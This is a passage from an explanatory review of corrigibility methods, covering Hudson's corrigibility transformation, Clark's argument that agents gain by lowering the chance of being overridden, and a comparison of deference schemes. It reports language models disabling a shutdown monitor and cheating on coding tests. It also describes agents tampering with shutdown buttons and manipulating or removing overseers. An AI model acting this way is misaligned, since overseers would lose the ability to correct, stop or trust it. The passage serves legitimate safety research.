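Hudson's method modifies almost any goal so that the agent accepts updates, including shutdown. It first gives the agent a way to refuse updates without losing any reward, so the agent has no reason to prevent them in ways that would reduce its reward. It then sets the reward for each action to the value the agent predicts that action would have if it refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The method also makes the agent myopic, meaning that it considers only the reward for its current choice.

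In one of Hudson's examples, an agent heads for a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the direct path disables such requests. The figures below are illustrative. Reaching the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, the chance of a request is 30% and the bonus is 0.1:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
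| Go straight and accept shutdown | 7 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Hudson proved that the transformed agent is corrigible and does as well as the original until the first request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping it, and that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal. In a small simulation of this example, agents with the transformed goal usually went straight to the target and accepted shutdown. Agents that had to accept every request, or earned extra reward for accepting, almost never did both.

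The method doesn't need a correct reward function. Carey's faulty robot would still head for the risky option, but it wouldn't give anything up to avoid the shutdown button on the way.

It shares two weaknesses with indifference. First, the agent has no reason to leave the button alone if tampering with it loses no points, and it will tamper if doing so gains even 0.1 points. Hudson notes that disrupting the update channel must therefore always lose the agent at least a little reward, and that an agent may also prevent updates by accident. Second, the agent plans as though it will never be stopped. An assistant might reserve three hotels, intending to cancel two on Friday, even though Alice has said she will switch it off on Thursday.

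Covering successor agents requires a separate extension, which assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson doesn't fully define such actions.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor and their goal was simply to pass, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time but still cheated in 92% of cases. This is expected, since the method makes an agent correctable without improving its goal. The comparison didn't include a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked just as well.

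### Override as a cost

*The Veto Variable*, by the mathematician Aaron Clark, describes the problem these methods address but doesn't propose a mechanism. If work is worth 10 points to an agent and there is a 30% chance that someone will stop it, the agent expects to lose 3 points, whatever the work is. The agent can gain by lowering that 30%. It might behave so well that nobody wants to stop it, but it might also make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or remove them.

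Clark's argument assumes an agent that has settled on its goal and doesn't think being overridden would correct any mistake. He concedes that this makes his basic claim nearly true by definition. More surprisingly, he claims that a correct goal of promoting human welfare doesn't solve the problem. Such a goal rules out harming humanity but may not rule out manipulating the few people who control the off switch.

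Clark assumes that the agent adds up welfare person by person and that manipulation harms only those it targets. Manipulation is then worthwhile unless the share of the population holding the switch is at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulation would recover. If it would recover 1% of a goal covering 8 billion people, about 80 million people would have to hold the switch. This threshold depends on a scaling ratio that Clark assumes is one. It doesn't apply if manipulating the overseers harms everyone, or if the agent treats manipulation as forbidden rather than as a harm to weigh against the benefits.

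Of the methods above, indifference offsets this loss, ranking outweighs it, and the corrigibility transformation leaves it out of the score. Uncertainty can turn it into a gain, because an agent that may be wrong about its goal benefits from correction. Clark points out that an agent certain of its goal can also benefit if it expects overseers to catch mistakes in how it pursues that goal.

### Obeying a human who is wrong

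The methods compare as follows:

| Method | If the reward function is wrong | If the human is wrong | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference from uncertainty | Waits only if its beliefs leave enough doubt | Stops asking if it expects her to err too often | None by its own estimate |
| Utility indifference | Accepts shutdown, but may damage the button for a small gain | Accepts a mistaken shutdown | Plans as though nobody will stop it |
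| Ranked terms | Still asks, if the terms above the task are accurate | Follows mistaken approvals and refusals | Needs an answer for every action |
| Shutdown orders first | Shuts down when told to | Accepts a mistaken shutdown, but can weigh her errors in the task | None until she orders a shutdown |
| Corrigibility transformation | Accepts updates | Accepts harmful updates too | None before the first request, apart from poor preparation for it |

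The case for uncertainty is strongest in the third column. Nayebi proved that an agent can meet his conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good. To show that people benefit from his scheme, he has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever, given what she knows, that is better than letting it act. In the earlier case where Alice dislikes most hotels and answers wrongly 40% of the time, always asking and obeying lost her 2.4 points on average. An uncertainty-based agent that knew her error rate would switch itself off instead, but under Nayebi's scheme that counts as a failure to defer.

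Unconditional obedience also has a downside when the agent's beliefs are right. When Alice erred 2% of the time, a 0.8% chance that the confident assistant had its range the wrong way round was enough to justify asking. If she errs 10% of the time, always asking loses 3.6 points per hotel when the range is right, and is justified only if that chance is above 9%. Designers who trust their users and doubt their own models should therefore prefer the obedient agent, but the case for an agent that uses its own judgement gets stronger as users become less reliable.

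Orders can also be malicious. Hudson warns that whoever controls the update channel could redirect a corrigible AI from broadly beneficial goals to private ones, and suggests commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to limit who can send updates and which updates they can send. An agent that learns what Alice wants has some protection, because instructions a thief sends from her phone are poor evidence of her wishes. But if its model is wrong, the agent can also mistake Alice's real instructions for a thief's and dismiss them.

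An agent could always obey an order to stop but remain free to decline to act when given permission. Obeying a mistaken "stop" usually loses only the value of the action, provided that stopping is safe, while obeying a mistaken "go" can do unlimited harm. In the example with the 40% error rate, such an agent would lose nothing. Benavoli and colleagues' two layers allow for this because only the shutdown order has absolute priority.
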